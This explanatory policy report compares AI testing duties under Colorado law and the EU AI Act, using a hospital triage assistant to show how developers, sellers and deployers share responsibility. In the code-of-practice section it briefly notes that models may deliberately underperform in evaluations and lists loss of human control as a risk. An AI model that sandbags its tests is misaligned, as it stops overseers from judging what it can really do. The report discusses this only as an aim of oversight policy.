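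The law also voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other party. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of this change. It gives some protection to small employers that have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but it covers only discrimination, so a contract can still leave them to bear the cost of a tool that is merely inaccurate.

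### Unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. His department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October, but final rules do not appear to have come out by early December. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. The department had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this statement would not bind the department later and that it had published no figures on the cost of compliance. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

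The lawsuit was still pending in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that the lawsuit could delay the new law, which no longer contains the duty of care that xAI challenged. Enforcement may be light in any case, since lawmakers gave the attorney general's department \$46,190 to implement the law in the first budget year, assuming the work would require two-fifths of one full-time employee.

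## How the EU AI Act distributes testing

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires testing directly, whereas Colorado now relies mainly on liability to encourage it. The Act divides the work among three groups. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and test the most powerful ones for dangerous capabilities. Companies that sell high-risk systems must test them for accuracy and robustness. Organisations that use those systems must follow the instructions, supervise the output and monitor the systems in use.

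The Act contains no rule that deployers must validate a system, though people often summarise it as requiring developers to test for danger and deployers to validate. A hospital in the EU could buy the triage assistant, switch it on and comply with the Act without first trying it on any of its own patient records, unless the instructions required a trial.

The original proposal for the Act did not include the three-way division. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 as a kind of product-safety law, in which one company makes a system for a particular purpose and is responsible for it. In November 2022, while lawmakers were still amending the draft, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, whose underlying model could serve many purposes in other companies' products. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the European think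 tank CERRE, describes the dispute that followed. Companies that built systems argued that they couldn't be responsible for risks from the model, and model companies replied that they couldn't be responsible for risks that arise only when someone puts the model into a system. Lawmakers didn't want each side to blame the other, so they gave model developers a separate set of duties.

### What the model's developer must do

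Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it tested the model and what the results were. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, regulators receive these documents only if they ask. Companies that want to build on the model get different documents, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own duties, but the developer can protect its trade secrets.

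artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of that second set. They include a general description of the model, its intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the data used to train and test it, but not the results of the developer's evaluations. The software company might therefore learn that the model sometimes misreads abbreviations, but not how often.

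Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set, unless the model poses "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

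Only developers of models with systemic risk must test for dangerous capabilities. *Article 55* (activeMind.legal) requires them to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but sets no pass mark. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

### What the seller of the system must do

Under the Act, the software company is the triage assistant's provider. The assistant is high-risk because Annex III (Council of the European Union, 2024) lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

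Article 9 requires the software company to set measures and thresholds that suit the assistant's intended purpose, then test the assistant against them before selling it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the assistant's life. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy buyers can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, how the assistant performs for particular groups of people. If the assistant flags too many patients over 70, the hospital should be able to find this in the instructions.

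The software company must then complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 to show that the assistant meets the Act's requirements. The seller of a hiring tool can do this assessment itself. But the triage assistant is probably also a medical device that needs an independent assessment. If so, an outside body would assess it under the medical-device rules and check the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment.

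The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no number, and the software company chooses the measure. Epic's first sepsis model scored much better by Epic's definition of sepsis than by Michigan's, which shows the weakness of letting the company choose. Article 10 reduces the problem by requiring test data to reflect the setting where customers will use the system. But a company with 400 hospital customers can't test under the conditions at every hospital.

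### What the hospital must do

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the hospital. The hospital must use the assistant according to its instructions and give competent, trained staff the authority to oversee it. It must monitor how the assistant operates and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to patients, it must stop using the assistant and tell the software company and the authorities.

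Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Recital 96* includes health care among public services, so a private hospital would probably have to do the assessment. Other private companies, such as a furniture factory that buys a hiring tool, would be exempt.

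| | Before release or use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documents the model, and tests for dangerous capabilities if it has systemic risk | Updates the documents, and reports serious incidents if the model has systemic risk |
| Software company | Tests accuracy and robustness, gives the results in the instructions, completes the conformity assessment | Collects and analyses performance data, reports serious incidents |
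| Hospital | Assigns trained staff to oversee the assistant, assesses its effects on rights | Checks input data it controls, monitors, keeps logs, reports problems |

### Why this falls short of local validation

Three of the hospital's duties come close to local validation. One is to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the assistant's purpose. The hospital might check that nurses record every patient's blood pressure and that laboratory results arrive on time. But an assistant can still miss a third of the emergencies even when its input data are perfect.

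The rights assessment is mostly descriptive, and the article does not require the hospital to count the assistant's errors. The hospital describes how and how often it will use the assistant, which groups it could affect, what could go wrong for them and how staff will respond. It can take much of this from the software company's information, and can sometimes reuse an earlier assessment.

The hospital's monitoring covers its own patients, but only after the assistant is in use and "on the basis of the instructions". It could still reveal a problem. For example, the accuracy figures in the instructions might imply that about one flag in five should be right in this emergency department. If the hospital finds that only one in ten is right, either its patients differ from the test patients or the assistant is less accurate than the software company stated. But checking flags can't reveal missed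 emergencies. To find those, the hospital would have to review unflagged patients, which the instructions may not mention.

The instructions could, however, make local validation compulsory, because the hospital must follow them. For example, they could require a silent run on 500 cases before anyone relied on the flags. The software company might like this requirement because it would catch problems early, or dislike it because it would put off buyers. Other EU or national laws could also require local validation, since Article 26 leaves deployers' duties under those laws in place.

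In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) called users' duties in the original proposal "quite limited" compared with providers' duties, and recommended adding the European Parliament's proposed new requirements for users. The original proposal required only that users' input data be relevant. The final Act also requires it to be representative, but still leaves performance testing to the provider.

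Engler and Renda also warned that a provider renting a model through an API would sell a system it could not fully observe, let alone control. They recommended discouraging this arrangement for high-risk uses. The final Act allows it, and the software company in the triage example depends on it.

Their warning is more convincing for some tests than for others. The software company can measure how many emergencies the assistant catches without seeing the model's weights, because it needs only the finished product and a set of cases with correct answers. It would have much more trouble learning why the assistant missed one patient, or whether the test cases were in the model's training data. It also can't promise that the assistant will stay accurate throughout its lifecycle if the developer can change the underlying model. The Act still makes the software company responsible, so the company's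 contract with the developer matters a great deal.

### How Article 25 moves the duties

The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current rules on when an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. A hospital becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose.

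The hospital then takes on all of a provider's duties, including testing and the conformity assessment. The original company stops being the provider of that particular system, although it remains the provider of the copies it sold to other customers. (Modifying the general-purpose model itself is a separate matter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does this becomes the model's provider only exceptionally, and the Commission's test depends mainly on how much computing power the change used.)

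The original company must help the new provider to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and made this duty more specific. The company must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, report known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, "including for testing and validation". It can still protect its trade secrets. But it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

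A different paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a part of it, even when nobody's role changes. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), published a month before the amendment, described the clause as covering AI systems, tools and services. The Omnibus added AI models by name, which should end any doubt about whether the model's developer has to sign. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model.

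The Omnibus also added fines for breaking these rules. The maximum for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a software start-up with a turnover of €5 million up to €150,000. The risk of such a large fine gives the developer a reason to negotiate with small customers it might otherwise ignore. But the Act doesn't specify how much access is enough, and a start-up may be reluctant to report the only company that can supply its model.

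### The same hospital as buyer and as provider

If the hospital buys the assistant and uses it unchanged, it is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The software company signs the written agreement with the model's developer, so the hospital has no automatic right to see the developer's test results. But Article 60 allows a provider to test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it, alone or with a future deployer, and the Omnibus extended this to medical devices. The hospital could host such a trial and get figures from its own patients before it buys.

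Now suppose the hospital belongs to a group that puts its own logo on the assistant. The group becomes the provider, although the product is the same and the software company still knows far more about it. According to Engler and Renda, the 2021 proposal would have made both the group and the software company providers after a rebranding. The final Act makes only the group the provider, but allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. A sensible hospital group would either use that contract to keep the testing with the software company or not rebrand the assistant.

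In the third case there is no triage product. The hospital subscribes to a general chatbot, and nurses paste in arrival notes and ask which patients are urgent. The chatbot wasn't high-risk when the hospital subscribed, but triage is a high-risk use, so the hospital has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and become the provider. It would need to test the chatbot's accuracy, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, probably with an outside body. If the chatbot's terms clearly rule out high-risk uses, its developer doesn't have to help with this work. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, but a company that forbids triage is unlikely to sign an agreement to support it.

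| Situation | Who must test performance before use | Help the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital buys the assistant unchanged | Software company | Written agreement with the model's developer |
| Hospital group puts its name on the assistant | Hospital group, unless a contract allocates the work differently | Documents, known failures and test access from the software company |
| Hospital uses a general chatbot for triage | Hospital | The same from the chatbot's provider, unless it ruled out high-risk uses |

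In the chatbot case, the heaviest duties fall on the hospital that prepared least. This is defensible, because the hospital chose to use the chatbot for triage and nobody else has tested it for that. It should also encourage hospitals to choose products that someone has tested. But the article doesn't specify how established a practice has to be before it changes the chatbot's purpose. If three nurses on the night shift start using the chatbot for triage, the hospital might become a provider without knowing it.

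According to Engler and Renda, a hospital is also a provider from the start if it pays a contractor to build an assistant just for its own use and under its own name. They warned that this gives software companies an incentive to work as contractors and leave the provider's duties to clients who may not fully understand the system.

### What the code of practice adds

Article 55 gives developers little detail on how to evaluate a model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives much more. The code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

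Developers who sign the chapter agree to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art. They must try to bring out the model's full abilities, with effort comparable to what they expect from people who might misuse it, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. They should also consider the tools and software that others may connect to the model. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The developer reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A hospital or software company that deploys the model has no general right to read the full report.

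The chapter also asks developers to find out what happens to their models after release. They can collect feedback from users and other affected people, and they invite companies further down the chain to report serious incidents. This matters because most reports under the Act go to someone other than the model's developer. For example, a hospital that finds a serious fault tells the software company and the authorities, but has no duty to tell the developer.

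Meyers and colleagues identify a larger gap for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Developers of these models have no comparable monitoring duties, and the Act doesn't require them to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that use their models. If such a model misread the same rare combination of drugs in many hospitals, each software company might notice the pattern among its own customers, but the developer might be the last to hear about it, even though only the developer could fix the fault in every product.

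Signing the code gives developers less legal protection than following an official standard would. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and carrying no presumption that those who follow them comply with the law. Still, developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until an official standard appears, and those who don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

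### What applies in December 2026

Only the model developers' testing duties are in force. They began on 2 August 2025, but the original Article 113 delayed the fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information from developers, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

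The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). The delay covers the provider's tests, the deployer's duties and all of Article 25. The triage assistant seems to belong to both groups, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Medical-device law applies to it in the meantime.

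Some systems will escape the new duties for longer. If the software company lawfully sells the first copy of its assistant before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, which is difficult for a product whose underlying model changes every few months.

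The Omnibus cited late technical standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the software company and its assessor have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means for a triage assistant. The Commission is supposed to have standards or other guidance ready in time, but the duties will begin on the new dates even if it doesn't. The Commission also has until August 2027 to decide which AI Act requirements it can limit for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. Its decision could change what the assistant's maker has to do.

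The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor for most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as its chatbot. National authorities supervise the triage assistant, because a company other than the model's developer made it. They would also supervise a hospital that turned the chatbot into a triage tool, so the AI Office and a national authority would each see part of the same problem.

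### Fixed roles or flexible ones

Meyers and colleagues think the Act relies too much on a straight line from model to system to deployer. Real products may combine several models, and companies often get them through online platforms that the Act hardly considers. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are another difficulty, because much of the risk depends on what the deployer lets them do. The paper argues for "value-chain neutrality", the principle that a law shouldn't favour one way of organising an industry without a good reason. (Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, and both would probably welcome flexible rules, but CERRE states that they have no responsibility for its contents.)

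Their example of what can go wrong is the EU's 2002 definition of communications services in terms of carrying signals over a network, which suited traditional phone companies. Internet calling services such as Skype later did much the same job but fell outside the definition, so competitors had different duties until the EU changed the law. The rebranded triage assistant raises a similar objection, since adding a logo changes who must test it without affecting how well it works.

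The case for fixed roles is that a flexible duty is easy to leave to someone else. If the Act asked whoever was best placed to test the assistant, the software company could argue that the hospital should do it because it has the patient records, and the hospital could argue that the company should because it has the engineers. The Act instead requires the software company to produce accuracy figures before it can sell the product. This also answers the complaint that hundreds of hospitals might each have to discover that the same product doesn't work.

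Meyers and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think it can be useful to make one company mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, because this avoids duplicated work. They object mostly to rigid roles afterwards, when unexpected harms appear and no one company has all the information. They would require everyone in the chain to share what the others need to resolve an incident. After the update that stopped the assistant's program finding the word "urgent", the developer would explain what it had changed, the software company would check its program and the hospital would supply its count of flags.

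## When the model changes between the two tests

The triage assistant can differ from the model that the developer tested even without an update from the developer. The software company may train the model further, write instructions for it, give it documents to consult and connect it to other software. The hospital then decides what the assistant may do in its systems.

| Change | Earlier results that may no longer hold | Who is best placed to notice |
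|---|---|---|
| Further training | Refusal and capability tests, accuracy figures | Software company, or the developer if the training runs on its servers |
| Instructions | Refusal tests, accuracy figures | Software company |
| Retrieved documents | Accuracy figures, findings that the model lacks some knowledge | Hospital for its own documents, software company for the rest |
| Tools | Capability tests, tests for unauthorised actions | Software company |
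| Permissions | Tests for unauthorised actions, the hospital's trial with staff | Hospital |
| Several models working together | Accuracy figures for each model alone | Software company within its product, hospital across products |

Further training changes the model's weights. If the software company trained the model on old arrival notes to teach it the hospital's abbreviations, it might also weaken the model's refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which ordinary, harmless training data accidentally had this effect. Routine triage wouldn't reveal the damage, so the company would have to repeat the refusal tests.

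Instructions can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Telling the model to answer every clinical question fully, for example, might remove some refusals that the developer wanted to keep.

Many products look up documents and add them to the model's input. If the hospital replaces its sepsis protocol, the assistant's accuracy may change even though the software hasn't. Documents can also affect the danger tests, since a specialist library may give the product knowledge that the developer found the model lacked.

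A tool is software that the model can operate, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A model that can run its own code can read the error messages and try again, so a test without that tool may understate what it can do. Permissions limit how the model can use a tool. If the assistant can reorder the queue itself, the same error rate could do much more harm than if it can only recommend an order, because a nurse may catch mistakes in a recommendation.

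When several models are used together, their errors can combine. Suppose one model summarises urgent patients' notes correctly 95% of the time, and a second identifies 90% of urgent patients when the summary is right. If every faulty summary leads to a miss, the pair identifies $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$ of urgent patients.

The models may also come from different companies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for CERRE, describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the alarms on the ward. The first company retrains its system on newer data, which makes the scores more accurate for older patients. But the ward system's maker validated it on the old scores, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Only the hospital is in a position to see both systems, because each supplier sees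 only its own.

### The case for starting with developers

Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's foundation model, including a company that only builds software around it. They identify two main risks. A downstream developer may weaken the model's safeguards, or may improve its abilities, which can happen through legitimate work. In a study they cite, most of the techniques examined improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

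They also acknowledge that confirmed cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce. This may be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm, but the scarcity is still a reason to be cautious about imposing new duties on thousands of companies.

Their case for regulating developers first is mostly practical, because developers have so many different customers. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Many of these customers can't see enough of the underlying model to know how their changes have affected it.

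Williams and colleagues would require developers to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks. Developers could test such modifications, leave a safety margin for them and tell customers which ones to avoid. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers could also monitor further training or block some of it.

Most of these controls would fail for a model whose weights anyone can download. A regulator with powers only over developers also couldn't act against a customer that made a model dangerous. Williams and colleagues would therefore be prepared to regulate some modifiers directly if serious harms continued despite voluntary guidance and rules for developers.

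One proposal would place duties on whoever modifies a model if two conditions are met. First, the original model must already be subject to regulation. Second, the modifier must have significantly altered its safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the developer, a large gain on tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of computing power. The modifier would then have to register with a regulator and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against that risk.

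The word "knowingly" leaves a gap, because a software company that weakens a model's refusals by accident and never tests for it could fall outside the rule. That gives companies a reason not to test. The developer could close much of the gap by supplying a short automated refusal test that every company retraining the model would have to run. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar in their proposals for voluntary guidance, which ask developers to provide or recommend tests for modified models.

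### One third of the original training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, as provider of the modified model, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

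For many large language models, the number of computing operations in training is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Suppose the developer trained a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. That took about $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is $8 \times 10^{24}$.

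The software company then trains the whole model further on two million arrival notes of 500 tokens each, or one billion tokens. This takes about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which is one 20,000th of the original amount. Because $P$ is the same in both calculations, the company would have to use a third as many tokens as the developer did to reach the threshold, or more than 13 billion arrival notes.

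If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a substitute threshold. This is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. In this example the substitute would be about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, less than half the real threshold. A developer that keeps the figure secret can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers, although this company would still be far below the limit.

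A company that becomes the provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55, including danger tests. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test now and expects more to do so as companies use more compute. Compute is a poor measure of what further training does to safeguards, although a high threshold spares thousands of small companies paperwork from which regulators would learn very little. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, points out that changes needing little compute can still greatly affect risk, and that companies further down the chain may struggle to measure how much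 compute they used.

Because the guidelines are not binding and the one-third figure is only indicative, the European Commission could in principle decide that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But in its published answers to common questions, the Commission describes passing one-third as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. A company would reasonably conclude that it would not become a provider below that figure.

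Williams and colleagues note that measuring the modified model's abilities would be a better guide to risk. But this means testing the model, so a rule that used this measure to decide who must test would require much of the testing before anyone knew whether the rule applied.

The one-third test doesn't work for tools. If the software company connects the model to a web browser and a program that runs code, it doesn't update any weights, so the training compute is zero however much more the product can do. The Act's separate rules on modifying high-risk systems might still apply to the finished assistant, but they don't require dangerous-capability tests.

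### Capability as a property of the whole system

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap leaves out the company that may know most about what a finished system can do. It holds that offensive capability belongs to the combination of the model, the harness (the software around the model) and the test method.

In one experiment, researchers planted nine security flaws in a small program and used a very small language model to look for them. With a harness that included conventional security tools and hand-written test inputs, the system found all nine. Without those parts, the model flagged two of the flawed lines but could not trigger any of the flaws. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the harness to suit these nine flaws, so they present the result as a case study.

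The experiment shows how misleading it can be to credit a model with a whole system's score. It is weaker evidence that harnesses make models more dangerous, because the conventional tools performed nearly all the work. Riegler and colleagues cite another study that is more persuasive on that point, in which the same model's success rate on 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

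If a harness can make that much difference, someone with a better one may get more from a model than its developer's testers did. The developer can't foresee every harness that others will build. Riegler and colleagues conclude that the duty to assess a system should depend on who controls it and who can foresee what it will do, so the duty can't fall to the developer alone. The company that assembles the harness decides what to connect to the model and can best foresee what this adds.

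Under the proposal, the developer should still test before release, describe its results as a lower bound and disclose the conditions under which it got them. The proposed duty to assess harnesses is for organisations that report capability figures or rely on them. Criminals who build harnesses won't comply with it, so the proposal still treats restricting access to some models as necessary.

One objection is that EU law already covers these companies, because anyone who puts an AI system into service can count as its provider. Riegler and colleagues reply that a company might build a harness only for internal use, and that the duties on companies that integrate general-purpose models are mostly about information. The first reply doesn't apply to the triage assistant, because its maker sells it and is clearly its provider. The second is stronger, because the maker's duties concern accuracy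 and robustness in triage, and nobody has to check whether the tools the maker added make the model better at hacking.

### The cost of testing every product

The argument that developers can't assess every system alone is convincing, but it doesn't show that every integrator should run a full set of danger tests. Suppose 3,000 companies build on a model and a specialist evaluation of each product costs \$200,000. One round would cost \$600 million, and a major update to the model might require another. There are also too few specialists, and Williams and colleagues warn that spreading the work across many more companies could lower its quality, both because of this shortage and because regulators would have less time for each report.

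Many of the results would be of little use anyway, because an assistant that accepts only arrival notes and returns only flags gives an attacker fewer opportunities than an ordinary chatbot does.

It would be cheaper to match the test to the change. In an invented example, 2,700 of the companies change only the instructions and documents, and run the developer's automated tests at \$2,000 each. The other 300 retrain the model or add powerful tools, and each pays a specialist \$50,000 to examine those changes. The total is \$20.4 million. The saving depends on sorting the companies correctly, since a change that looks harmless might matter. But fully testing every company's system would be a better use of money only if the sorting were very bad.

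### Testing likely configurations

The developer could reduce the work further by testing its model with the tools that customers will probably add. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test separately. But when testing for dangerous capabilities, it may be enough to give the model all ten tools and generous permissions. An extra tool can't lower the best result an attacker could get, because the attacker can always ignore it. If testers find no serious danger with all ten, customers who add only three have some reassurance.

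This shortcut doesn't work for performance. Adding a tenth tool might make the assistant miss more patients, so the software company still has to test the combination it sells. Even for danger, the shortcut depends on how hard the testers tried and whether they thought of the right tools. A company that connects the model to something new, such as laboratory equipment, can't rely on the result.

### Deciding when to test again

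Other industries require new checks after specified changes. Williams and colleagues give the example of aviation, where a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft design needs a supplemental certificate. The company must show how the new part affects the whole aircraft, and an extensive redesign may need a new certificate. In Europe, drug companies can notify the regulator of minor changes to an approved medicine, but must get approval before making major ones.

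The EU AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change not foreseen in the first assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the EU's general product guidance, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. It is less clear how large an effect must be to count.

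Schnurr wants the Commission's AI Office to clarify this with criteria, such as new functions that add risk or a significant change in accuracy, bias or robustness. The guidance would cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the arrangements for human oversight. It could also list examples that do and don't count as substantial. (Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave this project support or input.)

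Companies could still plan some changes in advance. This is sensible for a product that changes often, but it also gives the software company a reason to describe its plans broadly. A plan that said only "we may replace the model" would make the trigger almost useless. A better plan would commit the company in advance to a retest, and allow a replacement only if the new model caught at least 88% of emergencies on a fixed set of cases and met a limit on false flags.

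Small changes can also add up. If each of six updates lowers the assistant's sensitivity by one percentage point, it falls from 90% to 84%. A hospital that tested each version on 139 urgent cases would have a margin of error of about five points, so it probably wouldn't notice any single drop. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, while weighing the extra burden on companies. For that check to work, the company should compare the current version with the one originally assessed, not just with last month's.

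A list of changes to each product could still miss the problem with the ward alarms, because the ward system didn't change. Schnurr asks for guidance on who is responsible in such cases. Meanwhile, the hospital could make it a rule to recheck any system that uses scores from another system that has just changed.

Triggers also depend on people hearing about changes. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider. The provider might then keep giving out test results that no longer describe the system its customer is selling.

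### Specialists working for both sides

An outside specialist could test the finished product for both the developer and the software company. The developer would give the specialist a version of the model without refusals, and the software company would supply its tools and settings, so neither would have to reveal its secrets to the other. If 500 products used the same code-running tool with the same model, the specialist could test that combination once and share the result with the makers of all 500.

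However, specialists would be slow and expensive for routine changes. If a test takes four months and the developer replaces the model every three, the report will describe a version that nobody uses any more. Specialists would be most useful for major changes that affect many products.

Often a change will need only the simpler remedies. Suppose the software company lets the assistant order blood tests for patients it flags. If the developer has already tested the model's use of tools to act in other systems, the company could reuse that work. It would then run the assistant on old cases to check whether it orders the right tests and whether its flags have changed. The hospital would repeat a few supervised shifts, because a mistaken flag could now lead to an unnecessary blood draw before a nurse had read the flag.

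## What deployers can see and test

All of those checks require the hospital to run the assistant on old cases and to identify which version it is running. It may be unable to do either, because some products read only live patient records and some suppliers update their software without telling anyone. How much the hospital can learn depends on its access to the product and the systems behind it.

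| Kind of access | What the hospital can find out | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the product | How often it is wrong, for which patients, and whether it answers the same way twice | Why it is wrong |
| Fixing a version | Whether a new version does better or worse than the old one | What the supplier changed |
| Reading logs | Which data reached the assistant, and which version answered | What the model did with the data |
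| Seeing test reports | What the supplier tested, on whom, and how it defined success | Whether the results hold locally |
| Examining training data | Whether it contains the test cases, and which patients are scarce in it | How the model uses what it learned |
| Inspecting the model | Sometimes, what inside the model led to an answer | Often, the full reason |

Query access is enough for most local validation. The hospital can calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value from the assistant's inputs and outputs and a set of correct answers. The researchers in Michigan needed only these data to find the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model.

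### What an error rate leaves out

A model that saw the test cases during training may have memorised the answers. The hospital's own records are less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into the training data, unless the hospital gave them to the software company. To check for memorisation, the hospital could compare results for patients who arrived before the model finished training with results for those who arrived afterwards. Suppose the assistant catches 92% of the earlier emergencies and 84% of the later ones. The gap could be due to memorisation, but the later cases could also have been harder, and only a search of the training data would show whether the model had seen the earlier records. It is easier for the hospital to validate only on later patients, which requires knowing when training finished and having an assurance that nobody has since trained the model on the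 hospital's records.

Finding the reason for an error is harder. Suppose the assistant misses a 75-year-old patient but flags the same notes when the hospital changes the age to 45. Age evidently affected the answer, but the hospital can't tell from the outside whether the model learned from too few older patients, the software company's instructions mention age, or the company's program adjusts the score afterwards. Each cause needs a different remedy.

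The hospital can detect many hidden changes by running the same 500 old cases every month. Reusing the cases keeps new patients or note-taking habits from affecting the results. The output varies a little even when nobody has changed the product, so two runs on the same day might differ on 10 cases. If they do, and next month's run differs from the first on 40, somebody has almost certainly changed the product. The hospital still won't know whether the developer updated its model or the software company rewrote the model's instructions. If the hospital first runs the cases after a problem appears, it will have no earlier results for comparison.

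If the supplier keeps the old version available, a hospital can compare the two versions much more precisely by running both on the same patients. Suppose the old version catches 125 of 139 urgent patients and the new one catches 117, a fall from 90% to 84%. If the hospital had tested each version on a different batch of 139 urgent patients, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight percentage points, so the fall could be chance. When both versions run on the same patients, the hospital can look only at the cases where they disagree. Suppose the new version misses 10 patients whom the old one caught, and catches 2 whom the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

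Logs help to locate a fault. The assistant may have missed a patient with low blood pressure because the reading arrived an hour late, in which case the model was not at fault. A useful log records the data the assistant received, the version in use, the assistant's answer, and what the nurse did next. This information may be split between organisations, with the nurse's action in the hospital's records and the full instructions to the model in the software company's records.

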